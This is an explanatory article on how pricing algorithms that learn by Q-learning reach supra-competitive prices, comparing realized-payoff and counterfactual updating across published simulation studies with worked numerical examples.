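# Counterfactual and realized-payoff updating in pricing algorithms, and their effect on collusion

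## What do these pricing algorithms learn from, and what counts as collusion?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a firm's prices. Simple ones follow fixed rules, such as charging slightly less than the cheapest rival. Learning algorithms try out prices, record the profit from each, and shift toward the prices that have earned the most. Automated pricing is common in online retail. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices.

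The worry for competition policy is that learning algorithms in the same market could settle on high prices without any agreement or communication. Whether they do seems to depend heavily on a design choice that looks minor, which is how many of its estimates an algorithm revises after each period. It can revise only its estimate for the price it charged, using the profit it earned, or it can also work out what every other price would have earned and revise all of its estimates. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, ran both designs in the same simulated market. Prices settled well above the competitive level with the first design and at the competitive level with the second.

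### The price game

Two firms sell identical goods, and in every period each sets a price without seeing the other's. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, or the firms split the market if their prices are equal. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In the version that Asker and colleagues simulated, each unit costs 2 to produce, and buyers purchase one unit in total at any price up to 10 and nothing above it. The firms choose from 100 equally spaced prices between 0.01 and 10, about 0.10 apart.

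The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of the one-period game, where neither firm gains by changing its own price alone. If both firms charge 8, each sells half a unit at a margin of 6 and earns 3. A firm that drops to 7.90 sells the whole unit and earns 5.90, so 8 is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out almost every price above cost. If prices were continuous, the only equilibrium would be at cost, but the grid has two, 2.03 and 2.13. At 2.13 each firm earns about 0.065, and a firm that cut its price by one step would capture the whole market but earn only 0.028. The next price up, 2.23, is not an equilibrium because each firm earns 0.115 and could earn 0.129 by undercutting.

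The monopoly price maximizes the firms' joint profit. Here it is 10, which gives a joint profit of 8, or 4 each. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, whatever caused it.

This market is extreme because the smallest price cut takes every customer. The incentive to undercut is about as strong as a model can make it, and firms that act on it end up with almost no profit. Many other studies, including that of Calvano and colleagues, use a milder version in which the products differ somewhat and a cheaper firm wins only some of its rival's buyers.

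### Q-learning without memory

Most of these studies use Q-learning, an algorithm Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. Researchers chose it partly for convenience. Calvano and colleagues point out that it is popular among computer scientists and has only a few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning. They concede that little is known about the software firms use. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, thinks it unlikely that any real pricing program runs on Q-learning alone, and treats his simulations as a proof of concept.

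The simplest version of the algorithm is a table with one number for each feasible price. This number, called the payoff estimate and written W(p) or Q(p), is the algorithm's current estimate of what price p earns. Economists call this version stateless or memoryless because the table has no separate entries for different past events. The algorithm carries only its payoff estimates from one period to the next, so it cannot follow a rule that sets one price after a rival's price cut and another price otherwise.

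In each period, the greedy choice is the price with the highest payoff estimate. An algorithm that always made the greedy choice might never try a price whose estimate started too low, so designers add some form of exploration. In one form, the algorithm draws a price at random from the whole grid with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the greedy choice. Another form sets the starting estimates too high. Asker and colleagues drew each initial estimate at random between 10 and 20, although no firm in their market can earn more than 8 in a period. Whatever price the algorithm charges, the profit falls short of the estimate, so the estimate drops, and eventually another price has the highest estimate. The algorithm therefore tries many prices without ever choosing at random. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this optimistic initialization, and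 they found that final prices depend a good deal on the form of exploration.

After the choice comes the profit, and then the revision:

W(p) ← α·profit + (1−α)·W(p)

The new estimate is a weighted average of the latest profit and the old estimate. The weight on the latest profit, α, is called the learning rate and lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, each revision closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the profit, so if a price keeps earning the same amount, about seven revisions halve the gap. The lower α is, the more the estimate reflects older profits rather than the latest one.

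The formula above is for an algorithm that maximizes current profit only. The general version adds a term for the future:

W(p) ← α·[profit + β·(highest payoff estimate)] + (1−α)·W(p)

β is the discount factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that the algorithm gives to future profit. With β = 0.9, the estimate for a greedy price that earned 5 every period would rise toward 5/(1−0.9) = 50, the discounted value of earning 5 forever. If the algorithm also has memory, the table has a separate row for each remembered history (each "state"), and the highest estimate in the bracket comes from the row for the next state. In the basic experiments, β is 0 and the algorithm has no memory.

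Watkins designed Q-learning for a single decision maker in an environment with fixed rules, where it is guaranteed to find the best policy if it explores enough. That guarantee doesn't hold when two learners share a market, because firm A's profit from a given price depends on firm B's price, which changes as B learns. Calvano and colleagues explain that there is then no general guarantee that the algorithms will converge, or that the result will be close to optimal if they do.

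### Two ways to update the table

Realized-payoff and counterfactual updating apply the revision formula to different entries of the table. Under realized-payoff updating, the algorithm revises only the estimate for the price it charged. Under counterfactual updating, it revises the estimate for every price on the grid, using the profit that each price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

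Realized-payoff updating needs only the firm's own price and profit. It needs no model of the market and would run the same way if there were no rival. Counterfactual updating, in its exact form, requires the rival's price, the demand function, the firm's own costs, and the rule that divides buyers between the firms. It does not require the rival's costs or any theory of how the rival sets prices. If the rival charged 8, the calculation gives what a price of 6 would have earned against that 8, but does not account for how the rival might have responded to a 6.

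A one-period example illustrates the difference. It extends one from *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), in which firm A charges 7 and firm B charges 8. Cost and demand are as before, α is 0.1, and all of A's payoff estimates start at 6. For simplicity, prices are whole numbers. A is cheaper, so it sells the whole unit and earns 7 − 2 = 5.

| Price | A's profit against B's price of 8 | A's estimate after realized-payoff updating | A's estimate after counterfactual updating |
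|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 7 (charged) | 5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |

Both rules give the same result for the price that A charged: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. Realized-payoff updating changes only that row, while counterfactual updating also changes the others, using the profit A would have earned at each price. At 6, A would still have won the market, but at a margin of 4. At 8, it would have tied and sold half a unit at a margin of 6, for a profit of 3. At 9, it would have sold nothing.

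The two rules lead A to different greedy choices in the next period. A price of 7 was A's best reply to 8, and after counterfactual updating it has the highest estimate in the table, so A charges it again. After realized-payoff updating it has the lowest estimate, because it is the only price whose inflated starting value has been updated with a real profit. A therefore moves away from its best available price, possibly up to 9. For B, which sold nothing at 8, realized-payoff updating lowers W(8) from 6 to 5.4 but doesn't indicate which price would have done better. Counterfactual updating would also show that B would have earned 4 at a price of 6. The algorithms therefore learn much less from each period under realized-payoff updating, although this example doesn't establish where prices end up after thousands of periods.

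Real pricing software probably lies somewhere between the two rules. Asker and colleagues argue that even a simple shopkeeper who sees what sells at one price draws some conclusion about what would have sold at another. They regard the rules as the ends of a spectrum, and expect a firm's place on it to depend on its data and on how much it will invest in the algorithm's design.

### Other names for the two rules

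Asker and colleagues call realized-payoff updating "asynchronous" and exact counterfactual updating "perfect synchronous", and much of the later literature on pricing follows them. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, restates the pricing experiments in terms that computer scientists use for online learning. These are full feedback, where the learner sees after each round the payoff every action would have produced, and bandit feedback, where it sees only the payoff of the action it took. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler learns nothing about the machines he did not play.) The terms correspond closely to the two kinds of updating, but feedback is the information that reaches the learner, while an updating rule determines which estimates the learner revises with it. A program could receive full feedback and still revise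 only one estimate.

"Asynchronous" has at least two other meanings. In general reinforcement learning, it covers any method that updates only part of the table at a time. *Doubly-Asynchronous Value Iteration* (Tian, Young and Sutton, 2022) uses it for a planning method that updates one state at a time, in any order. For Q-learning, *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) contrasts a synchronous setting, where a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair, with an asynchronous one, where the learner has only samples from the single path it followed. The usage in pricing is similar but not the same. An algorithm with memory that updates every price in the current row of its table, but no other rows, is "synchronous" for Asker and colleagues and asynchronous in the broader sense. They acknowledge in a footnote that their terms are a slight abuse of language.

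The other meaning of "asynchronous" concerns the timing of price changes, and the risk of confusion is greater here. In an appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), an "asynchronous pricing game" is one in which sellers set their prices one after another. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two firms reprice at random moments and vary how often those moments coincide. They find that asynchrony hampers collusion, most of all when the algorithms are stateless. This does not contradict the finding that asynchronous updating leads to high prices, because all of their algorithms use realized-payoff updating and only the timing of price changes varies.

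### Two senses of collusion

Some researchers define collusion by its outcome. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, say it occurs when an algorithm's expected payoff is strictly above the payoff in the one-period Nash equilibrium. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) applies the term in much the same way to prices above that equilibrium. Collusion in this sense is easy to measure. A common index, used by Conjeaud and colleagues, subtracts the competitive profit from the firms' average profit and divides the result by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In the game above, each firm earns 0.065 at the competitive price of 2.13 and 4 at the monopoly price. If both charge 8, each earns 3, and the index is about 0.75.

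Other economists, such as Calvano and colleagues, call high prices collusive only if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them. Each firm keeps its price high because it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain from a cut. In their 2023 note, they call this genuine collusion. They call it spurious when algorithms charge high prices only because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. One way to tell the two apart is to force one algorithm to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it.

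By this stricter standard, the stateless algorithms described above cannot collude. Without memory, an algorithm cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, and with β = 0, the prospect of punishment would not affect its estimates anyway. If such algorithms reach high prices, those prices must have another cause.

Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would probably soon drop a program that grossly fails to optimize, so spurious collusion, unlike genuine collusion, could hardly become a concern for antitrust authorities. That seems hasty, because it assumes that the firm notices, and a firm that earns 3 per period where competition would leave it 0.065 has little reason to look for a fault. The buyer pays 8 whether the collusion is genuine or spurious. Hartline writes that such outcomes are "definitely not competitive", whether or not one calls them collusive. The law mainly targets explicit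 agreements between firms, and neither genuine nor spurious collusion between independent algorithms involves one.

From here on, "collusion" means supra-competitive prices, whatever their cause, because that is what the experiments on updating rules measure. "Genuine collusion" means supra-competitive prices sustained by learned punishment.

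## What did the original price experiments find?

Asker and colleagues first reported their experiments in a 2021 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*. They published a five-page summary in 2022 and the full paper in 2023. The main experiment uses the two-firm Bertrand market described above. Both algorithms are of the simplest kind, with no memory and β = 0. They always make the greedy choice and have a learning rate α of 0.1.

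In the code that Asker and colleagues print in their appendix, a single setting determines which updating rule the algorithms use. Under both rules, the program calculates in every period what each of the 100 prices would have earned against the rival's price. Counterfactual updating uses these results to revise all 100 payoff estimates, while realized-payoff updating discards 99 of them and revises only the estimate for the price charged. Asker and colleagues ran each version 100 times. The algorithms never choose at random, so the runs differ only in their randomly drawn starting estimates.

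### The effect of the high starting estimates

The starting estimates lie between 10 and 20, higher than any price can earn. With realized-payoff updating, a price the algorithm has never charged keeps its inflated estimate, so the algorithm can't settle until it has charged all 100 prices, including the 20 that are below cost.

In practice, an algorithm that learns only from realized payoffs has to charge most prices many times. Two firms that share the market at a price of 8.34 earn 3.17 each, and each stays there only if its estimates for all other prices have fallen to about 3.17 or lower. If a price earns nothing, an estimate that starts at 15 needs about 15 revisions to fall that far, so 100 prices take roughly 1,500 periods, and more if some of them earn a profit along the way. Counterfactual updating is much faster because it revises all 100 estimates in every period. After 44 periods,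 the starting values make up less than 1% of any estimate.

### Results with two firms

With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs ended at the competitive price of 2.13, after about 105 periods. With realized-payoff updating, final prices ranged from 5.06 to the monopoly price of 10, with a median of 8.34. Asker and colleagues report that the middle half of these runs ended between 7.33 and 9.14. Most of these runs had settled by period 2,500, and the last by about period 4,600.

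The median price of 8.34 corresponds to about 0.79 on the profit index, where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is monopoly. Even the lowest price, 5.06, corresponds to 0.37. Prices also tended to rise further above the competitive price as the algorithms learned.

Asker and colleagues trace one run of each kind. In the counterfactual run, firm 1 opened at 4.05 and its rival at 0.92, which is below cost. By period 3 the rival had raised its price to 3.14. In period 10 firm 1 dropped to 2.94 to undercut that price, but the rival simultaneously moved to 3.84 to undercut firm 1's old price of 4.05. After a few more mistimed moves like these, the firms undercut each other step by step and reached 2.13 by period 70.

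In the realized-payoff run, by contrast, every price firm 1 charged in the first 1,118 periods earned less than estimated, so its estimates only fell. An estimate first rose in period 1,119. The two firms then happened to charge the same price 22 times before they settled at 8.89 in period 1,645.

The starting estimates are the only source of randomness in these runs, so they must account for the whole spread in final prices under realized-payoff updating, from 5.06 to 10. Arbitrary differences in these estimates can therefore lead one market to a price about twice that of another with the same costs, buyers and software. Under counterfactual updating, the starting estimates had no effect on the final price. A larger set of 1,000 runs gave nearly the same results. The median final price with realized-payoff updating was 8.39 and the minimum was 4.65. A few of the counterfactual runs ended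 at 2.03, the other competitive price on the grid.

Asker and colleagues also ran each algorithm alone in the market. Both found the monopoly price of 10 in every run, in about 50 periods with counterfactual updating and 1,235 with realized-payoff updating. So realized-payoff updating finds the best price, though slowly, when it has no rival. In this market, it fails to do so when the profit from each price depends on another algorithm that is learning in the same way.

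### More than two firms

Adding firms brings prices down quickly. Asker and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of firms. With counterfactual updating, prices never ended above the competitive price. The table shows the results for realized-payoff updating.

| Firms | Highest competitive price | Median final price | Highest final price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
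| 2 | 2.13 | 8.39 | 10.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.84 | 10.00 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 7.38 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 3.34 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.23 | 0.1% |

Adding a third firm has the largest effect. Most three-firm runs still end above the competitive price, but the median falls from 8.39 to 2.84, probably because all three firms have to arrive at the same high price and each gets a smaller share of the profit when they do.

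The figure for five firms somewhat overstates the problem, because the competitive price changes with the fifth firm. At a price of 2.13, four firms earn 0.032 each, and a firm that undercut the others would earn 0.028, so none gains by undercutting. Five firms earn only 0.026 each at that price, less than a firm would earn by undercutting, so 2.13 is no longer an equilibrium. A run that ends at 2.13 therefore counts as competitive with four firms but supra-competitive with five. With six firms, the share falls to 2.1%.

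Asker and colleagues conclude that prices above the competitive level can be relatively frequent in markets with four to six competitors. That seems too strong for this market. With five firms, at least three quarters of the runs end exactly at the competitive price, and the highest price in 1,000 runs is 3.34.

### Other kinds of market

The Bertrand market with identical goods is an extreme case, so Asker and colleagues repeated the comparison in two others. In the first, the products differ and demand follows a logit formula, which is common in empirical work on real industries. With two firms, firm 1 sells

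e^(40−4p₁) / (1 + e^(40−4p₁) + e^(40−4p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator stands for buyers who purchase nothing. Under this formula, a firm that is one grid step cheaper than its rival sells about 1.5 times as much, whereas with identical goods it would take the whole market.

The result for two firms barely changes. All 100 counterfactual runs ended at the competitive price, which is now 2.53. The realized-payoff runs had a median price of 8.59 and a minimum of 6.17. The formula implies that a cartel would charge about 9.3, the joint monopoly price, and some realized-payoff runs went above that, up to 10.

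Adding firms lowers prices less when goods are differentiated than when they are identical. With three firms, the median price is 6.37, compared with 2.84 for identical goods. Prices are above the competitive level in 71.9% of runs with four firms, 66.6% with five and 60.6% with six. Asker and colleagues suggest that their main results may therefore understate how often high prices occur in larger markets.

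Those shares count any excess over the competitive price, however small. With five firms, the median price is 2.43, one grid step above the competitive price of 2.33. Three quarters of the runs end at 2.63 or below, although at least one reached 9.90. One step still matters to the firms because it raises their margin of 0.33 by nearly a third. But the median is far below the near-monopoly prices of the two-firm market, and the 60.6% for six firms is not the share of markets with prices that high.

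The second alternative is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. The price is 10 minus total output, and cost is again 2. In equilibrium each firm produces 2.67, which gives a competitive price of 4.67. Joint profit is highest at a price of 6. All the counterfactual runs ended at 4.67, while the realized-payoff runs had a median of 5.84 and ranged from 5.24 to 6.42. The two firms together earn 15.97 at that median price, compared with 14.22 at the competitive price and 16 at the monopoly price, so they capture nearly all of the extra profit available.

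The range of quantities allowed in this design favors high prices. The firms could choose only quantities between 1.51 and 3, so the price could never fall below 4 but could rise to almost 7. Two firms that picked quantities at random from that range would produce an average price of about 5.49, well above the competitive level. More than three quarters of the realized-payoff runs ended higher than that, so the range may explain some of the result but can't explain all of it.

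### What earlier experiments had found

Earlier work had already found high prices among Q-learners. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated firms that chose quantities. Even when they could not punish each other, the firms generally learned to restrict output, though usually not as far as a cartel would. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) had shown that Q-learners can end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by not cooperating.

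Calvano and colleagues point out that output in the 2008 results fell furthest when the algorithms had no memory and no concern for future profit. This is odd because punishment cannot support a high price under those conditions. They suspected that these algorithms had simply failed to learn the best strategy.

Other experiments with quantity competition had mixed results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation of two Q-learners without memory that choose whole-number quantities from 0 to 9. They ended at an average of 2.95 units each, close to the equilibrium quantity of 3. Taywade, Harrison and Bagh (2022), in *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, used learners that see only their own profit and choose at random in a tenth of all periods. They found varying degrees of collusion in small markets. They also report that Xu (2020)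 found convergence to the equilibrium in a version of Waltman and Kaymak's set-up that allowed continuous quantities. These studies differ in how the algorithms explore and in how finely they divide the range of quantities, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Output in quantity competition can evidently stay low under realized-payoff updating, but it doesn't always.

The results of Calvano and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Asker and colleagues. Their algorithms also use realized-payoff updating, and in the main experiment, with one period of memory and β = 0.95, the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. But prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when they removed the memory, or when they kept it and lowered β. At β = 0.35 the index was 0.16, and as much as 0.12 of that could come from the coarse price grid. In the baseline of Asker and colleagues,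 algorithms with no memory and β = 0 reached 0.79.

The most obvious difference is exploration. At the rate Calvano and colleagues used in their representative experiment, each algorithm makes about 250,000 random choices over its lifetime. An algorithm without memory would try each of its 15 prices more than 16,000 times this way. The algorithms in Asker and colleagues' baseline make no random choices. The initial estimates also differ. Calvano and colleagues set each one to what the price would earn on average against a rival that chose at random. Limited exploration may therefore explain much of the 8.34 in the baseline, although Asker and colleagues found that adding random exploration lowered their prices but left most runs above the competitive level.

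Asker and colleagues added a comparison between updating rules. The algorithms in the earlier pricing and quantity experiments learned from the profit they earned, so it was impossible to tell from those experiments how much of the price increase came from that choice. Asker and colleagues changed the updating rule and kept the market, the learning rate and the distribution of starting estimates fixed, so the difference between 2.13 and 8.34 in their market is an effect of the rule. That effect might still appear only in combination with the other settings, such as the absence of random exploration.

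### What the design leaves out

The simulated market has no noise, so the same pair of prices always earns the same profits, and an algorithm never has to work out whether a bad period was due to its price or to bad luck. Related experiments give mixed evidence on whether noise would change the outcome. Taywade and colleagues added random fluctuations in demand to their quantity game and saw no significant change. They contrast this with work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, who used a different kind of learning algorithm and found high prices when noise was low, but prices indistinguishable from the equilibrium when it was high.

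Costs and demand also stay the same for the whole run, which matters more for realized-payoff updating because it takes longer to settle. Asker and colleagues use 30 seconds per period as an illustration. At that pace, the 4,600 periods for realized-payoff updating take about 38 hours, and the 105 periods for counterfactual updating take less than one hour. If firms changed prices once a day, counterfactual updating would need about three and a half months to settle. Realized-payoff updating would need more than twelve years, and few markets stay the same for that long. A firm could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulation first, but then the result depends on how well the simulation matches the market and the rival.

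The third omission is a rival that learns differently. In the baseline, both firms run the same algorithm with the same settings and start learning in the same period. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, criticize this feature of Q-learning experiments because real competitors are not committed to using the same algorithm. They also argue that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive equilibria for them to matter to a firm. The first objection applies directly to the baseline, but the second applies mainly to algorithms with memory, which can take hundreds of thousands of periods to converge. When Asker and colleagues paired a realized-payoff algorithm with a counterfactual one in the market with identical goods, both firms ended at a price of 2.13 in all 100 runs.

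## Why does learning only from realized payoffs lead to high prices?

In the realized-payoff run that settled at 8.89, each firm earned about 3.45 per period. Either firm could have charged one grid step less, 8.79, taken the whole market and earned 6.79. Neither did, because each firm's algorithm estimated that 8.79 would earn no more than 3.45. Explaining the high prices means showing how the algorithms come to underestimate the payoff from undercutting, and why further play doesn't correct the estimates.

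There are two explanations, which apply to different algorithms. Asker and colleagues show that algorithms that always make the greedy choice can get stuck charging the same price. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a cycle called spontaneous coupling, which can keep prices high even if the algorithms keep exploring at random.

### How greedy algorithms lock in

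Suppose both firms charge the same price p\*, and write π(p\*, p\*) for the profit each earns by sharing the market there. Asker and colleagues prove that the firms will charge p\* forever if two conditions hold for each of them:

1. Its estimate for p\* is at least as high as its estimate for any other price.
2. The profit π(p\*, p\*) is also at least as high as its estimate for any other price.

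By condition 1, both firms charge p\* (if ties go to p\*). Each then replaces W(p\*) with α·π(p\*, p\*) + (1−α)·W(p\*). Both π(p\*, p\*) and the old W(p\*) are at least as high as every other estimate in the table, so their weighted average is too. Realized-payoff updating leaves the other estimates unchanged, so both conditions hold in every later period. The price pair is therefore a rest point, where both firms keep charging p\* while W(p\*) moves toward π(p\*, p\*).

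This argument doesn't depend on the profit from undercutting p\*, so p\* doesn't have to be an equilibrium price. At 8.89, the argument only requires the estimate for 8.79 to be no higher than 3.45. A firm that wins the market at 8.79 earns 6.79, so a win could not have pulled the estimate below 3.45. The firm must have charged 8.79 when its rival charged the same price, which earned it 3.39, or a lower price, which earned it nothing. That result became irrelevant once the rival moved up to 8.89, but the algorithm could only correct its estimate by charging 8.79 again.

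The conditions cannot hold at the start of the experiment, because every estimate starts above 10 and no shared price earns a firm more than 4. In their formal proposition, Asker and colleagues allow starting estimates low enough to satisfy both conditions immediately, and they conclude that the algorithms can converge to any price on the grid. In their simulations, where the estimates start too high for this, the algorithms can lock in on a price only after the estimates have fallen. They can never lock in on a price below cost, because sharing the market at that price would bring a loss, and the estimates for prices above cost never drop below zero.

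Xu and Zhao study greedy Q-learners in games like the Bertrand market, with prices above cost, and prove that the firms always end up charging the same price, whatever their starting estimates. Two firms can't settle at different prices because the more expensive one sells nothing, so its estimate of what that price earns falls until another price has a higher estimate. They also can't cycle between prices forever. The result is specific to markets where the cheaper firm makes every sale. If products differ, the more expensive firm keeps some customers, and Xu and Zhao note that the algorithms may then settle at different prices.

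### Why the shared price tends to be high

Lock-in can happen at the competitive price too, but condition 2 is much harder to satisfy there. Two firms can lock in at 10 only if all their other estimates are 4 or lower. At 5.06, the lowest final price in the 100 baseline runs, the limit is 1.53, and at 2.13 it is 0.065.

As the estimates fall, they reach the limits for high prices first. If a price earns nothing, an estimate that starts at 15 needs about 13 revisions to fall to 4 but about 52 to fall to 0.065. The algorithms therefore have many chances to lock in at a higher price long before they could settle at 2.13, and they need only one. Which price they lock in at depends on the starting estimates.

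Firms that charge the same price in one period won't necessarily stay there. Suppose one firm has been winning the market at some price and its rival then matches it, halving the first firm's profit. If any of the first firm's estimates for other prices is higher than its new profit, its estimate for the shared price will eventually fall below that one, and the firm will switch prices. This is why the two firms in the run that ended at 8.89 matched prices 22 times before they stayed together. With three firms at 8.89, each earns only 2.30, so all of their estimates for other prices have to fall further before the firms will stay.

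Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, proves that even with wrong estimates, two greedy Q-learners never average less than the competitive profit in the long run, and that from some starting estimates they average more. The proof covers a class of games where the competitive action is the least cooperative one available. Profits can rise above the competitive level because, if both algorithms happen to choose the most cooperative action while their estimates for it are low, both estimates rise and the algorithms choose it again. If an algorithm's estimates for all other actions fall below the competitive profit, it stays with the competitive action, which never earns less than that profit whatever the rival does.

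### Experience-based equilibrium

Economists have an equilibrium concept that fits these rest points. Fershtman and Pakes (2012), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, developed it to study industries in which firms have lasting private information, and their example concerns the maintenance of electricity generators. As Asker and colleagues apply it to pricing algorithms, an experience-based equilibrium has three conditions:

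1. Each firm takes the action with the highest payoff estimate.
2. Play stays within a fixed set of states. An algorithm without memory has only one state, so this holds automatically.
3. The estimate for the action a firm takes equals what that action earns on average.

The concept requires only that the firm's profit estimates for other actions be no higher than its estimate for the action it takes. A Nash equilibrium requires that the actual profits from other actions be no higher. Two firms charging 8.89 meet the first requirement but not the second. Their estimates are correct for 8.89, which they charge in every period, but wrong for 8.79, which they never charge.

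Experience-based equilibrium is useful for classifying rest points but doesn't predict prices. A market could be in one at 8.89 or at 2.13, depending on the estimates in the two tables. The argument about falling estimates is still needed to explain why the simulations seldom end near the bottom of the price range.

### Spontaneous coupling in a two-price market

Lock-in depends on the algorithms never trying another price. Suppose a firm at 8.89 has an estimate of 3.00 for 8.79 and tries that price at random. It earns 6.79, and the estimate rises to 3.38. A second trial raises it to 3.72, which is above the estimate of 3.45 for 8.89, so undercutting becomes the greedy choice. Random exploration should therefore eventually break the lock-in. But when Asker and colleagues added random exploration, most runs still ended above the competitive price. A different mechanism is needed to explain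 how prices can stay high while the algorithms explore.

Banchio and Mantegazza illustrate their explanation with a market in which two firms have no costs and can charge only 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and the cheaper firm serves all of it. If both charge 0.5, they sell 2.5 units between them and earn 0.625 each. If both charge 2, they sell one unit between them and earn 1 each. A firm that charges 0.5 against 2 sells all 2.5 units and earns 1.25.

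| A firm's own price | Its profit if the rival charges 0.5 | Its profit if the rival charges 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so a price of 2 is dominated and 0.5 is the competitive price. This should be an easy problem for a learning algorithm.

When two firms use greedy algorithms with realized-payoff updating and start with the same profit estimates, all above 1, they always choose the same price. They therefore see only the profits from matching, which are 0.625 at a price of 0.5 and 1 at a price of 2. The firms switch between the two prices while their estimates fall. Only the estimate for 0.5 can drop below 1, so they eventually settle at 2. Firms that start with the same estimates settle at 0.5 only if the estimate for 2 starts at 0.625 or lower and the estimate for 0.5 starts above the estimate for 2.

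Now add rare random exploration, with α = 0.1. Both firms have been charging 2 for a long time, so both have an estimate of 1 for it. For the low price, A's estimate is 0.9 and B's is 0.85. Every so often A tries 0.5 at random and earns 1.25. After three such trials, spaced far enough apart for B's estimate for 2 to recover in between, A's estimate for 0.5 has reached 0.995. The table starts with the fourth trial and shows the estimates after each period. (The starting numbers are only an illustration.)

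| Period | A's price | B's price | A's estimate for 0.5 | A's estimate for 2 | B's estimate for 0.5 | B's estimate for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (random) | 2 | 1.020 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.043 | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 0.829 |

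In period 1, A's experiment makes undercutting its greedy choice. A undercuts again in period 2, so B earns nothing for a second period. B's estimate for 2 falls below its estimate for 0.5, and B also switches to the low price. From period 3 both firms earn 0.625. They revise their estimates for 0.5 in every period, so those estimates fall quickly, but they don't revise their estimates for 2. A's estimate for 2 remains at 1, although charging 2 against B's 0.5 would earn nothing. After two periods of low prices, both firms' estimates are higher for 2 than for 0.5, and they return to 2 together. Each then earns 1, which confirms the high estimate, and prices stay high until exploration starts the cycle again.

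B switches only because a price of 2 stopped earning money, but the episode looks like a price war that punishes A for its price cut. An outsider who saw only the prices would have trouble telling this from punishment, which is why Banchio and Mantegazza argue that spontaneous coupling should count as a form of collusion.

The cycle can also fail with other starting numbers, because one firm may return to a price of 2 a period or two before its rival. That firm then earns nothing, lowers its estimate for 2, and goes back to 0.5. If enough failed returns bring both firms' estimates for 2 below 0.625, the low price remains the greedy choice. Random trials of the high price during a low-price phase also lower the outdated estimate, since they usually earn nothing. Frequent exploration therefore works against coupling by revealing both the gain from undercutting and the loss from being undercut.

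Xu and Zhao see a longer version of this pattern in a market with ten prices. After a random price cut, the firms undercut each other until one reaches a price so low that even winning the whole market earns less than the stored estimate. That estimate then falls, and both firms jump back to higher prices. If they happen to land on the same high price and exploration is rare, they can stay there for a long time.

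### The same market with counterfactual updating

With counterfactual updating, the high price can't last. Suppose both firms charge 2, and their algorithms estimate that a price of 2 earns 1 and a price of 0.5 earns 0.9. In each period, both algorithms calculate that 0.5 would have earned 1.25 against the rival's 2, and they raise their estimate for 0.5 toward 1.25. After four periods, without any experiments, that estimate reaches 1.02, which exceeds the estimate for 2, so both firms cut their prices.

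While both firms charge 0.5, each algorithm also calculates that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for 2 loses a tenth of its value every period and approaches 0. Its estimate for 0.5 approaches 0.625. With realized-payoff updating, the estimate for 2 would have stayed near 1, and the firms would have returned to charging 2.

The calculated profit from charging 0.5 always exceeds that from charging 2, by 0.25 if the rival charged 2 and by 0.625 if it charged 0.5. Each period, the gap between the two estimates becomes a weighted average of the old gap and one of these positive numbers. So the estimate for 0.5 eventually overtakes the estimate for 2 and stays ahead, whatever the rival does.

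### Why matching distorts the estimates

The profits in this market also show why correlation between the firms' prices matters so much. Suppose the rival charges 2 in a fraction q of all periods, regardless of what the firm does. Charging 2 then earns q on average, while charging 0.5 earns 0.625 + 0.625q, which is larger for every q. An algorithm facing this rival would come to prefer the low price, even with realized-payoff updating, provided it kept trying both prices.

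If the two firms always charge the same price, however, the averages are 1 for the high price and 0.625 for the low one. These are accurate averages of what the firm earned, but they are misleading about what it would earn by changing its price alone, because it has never done so.

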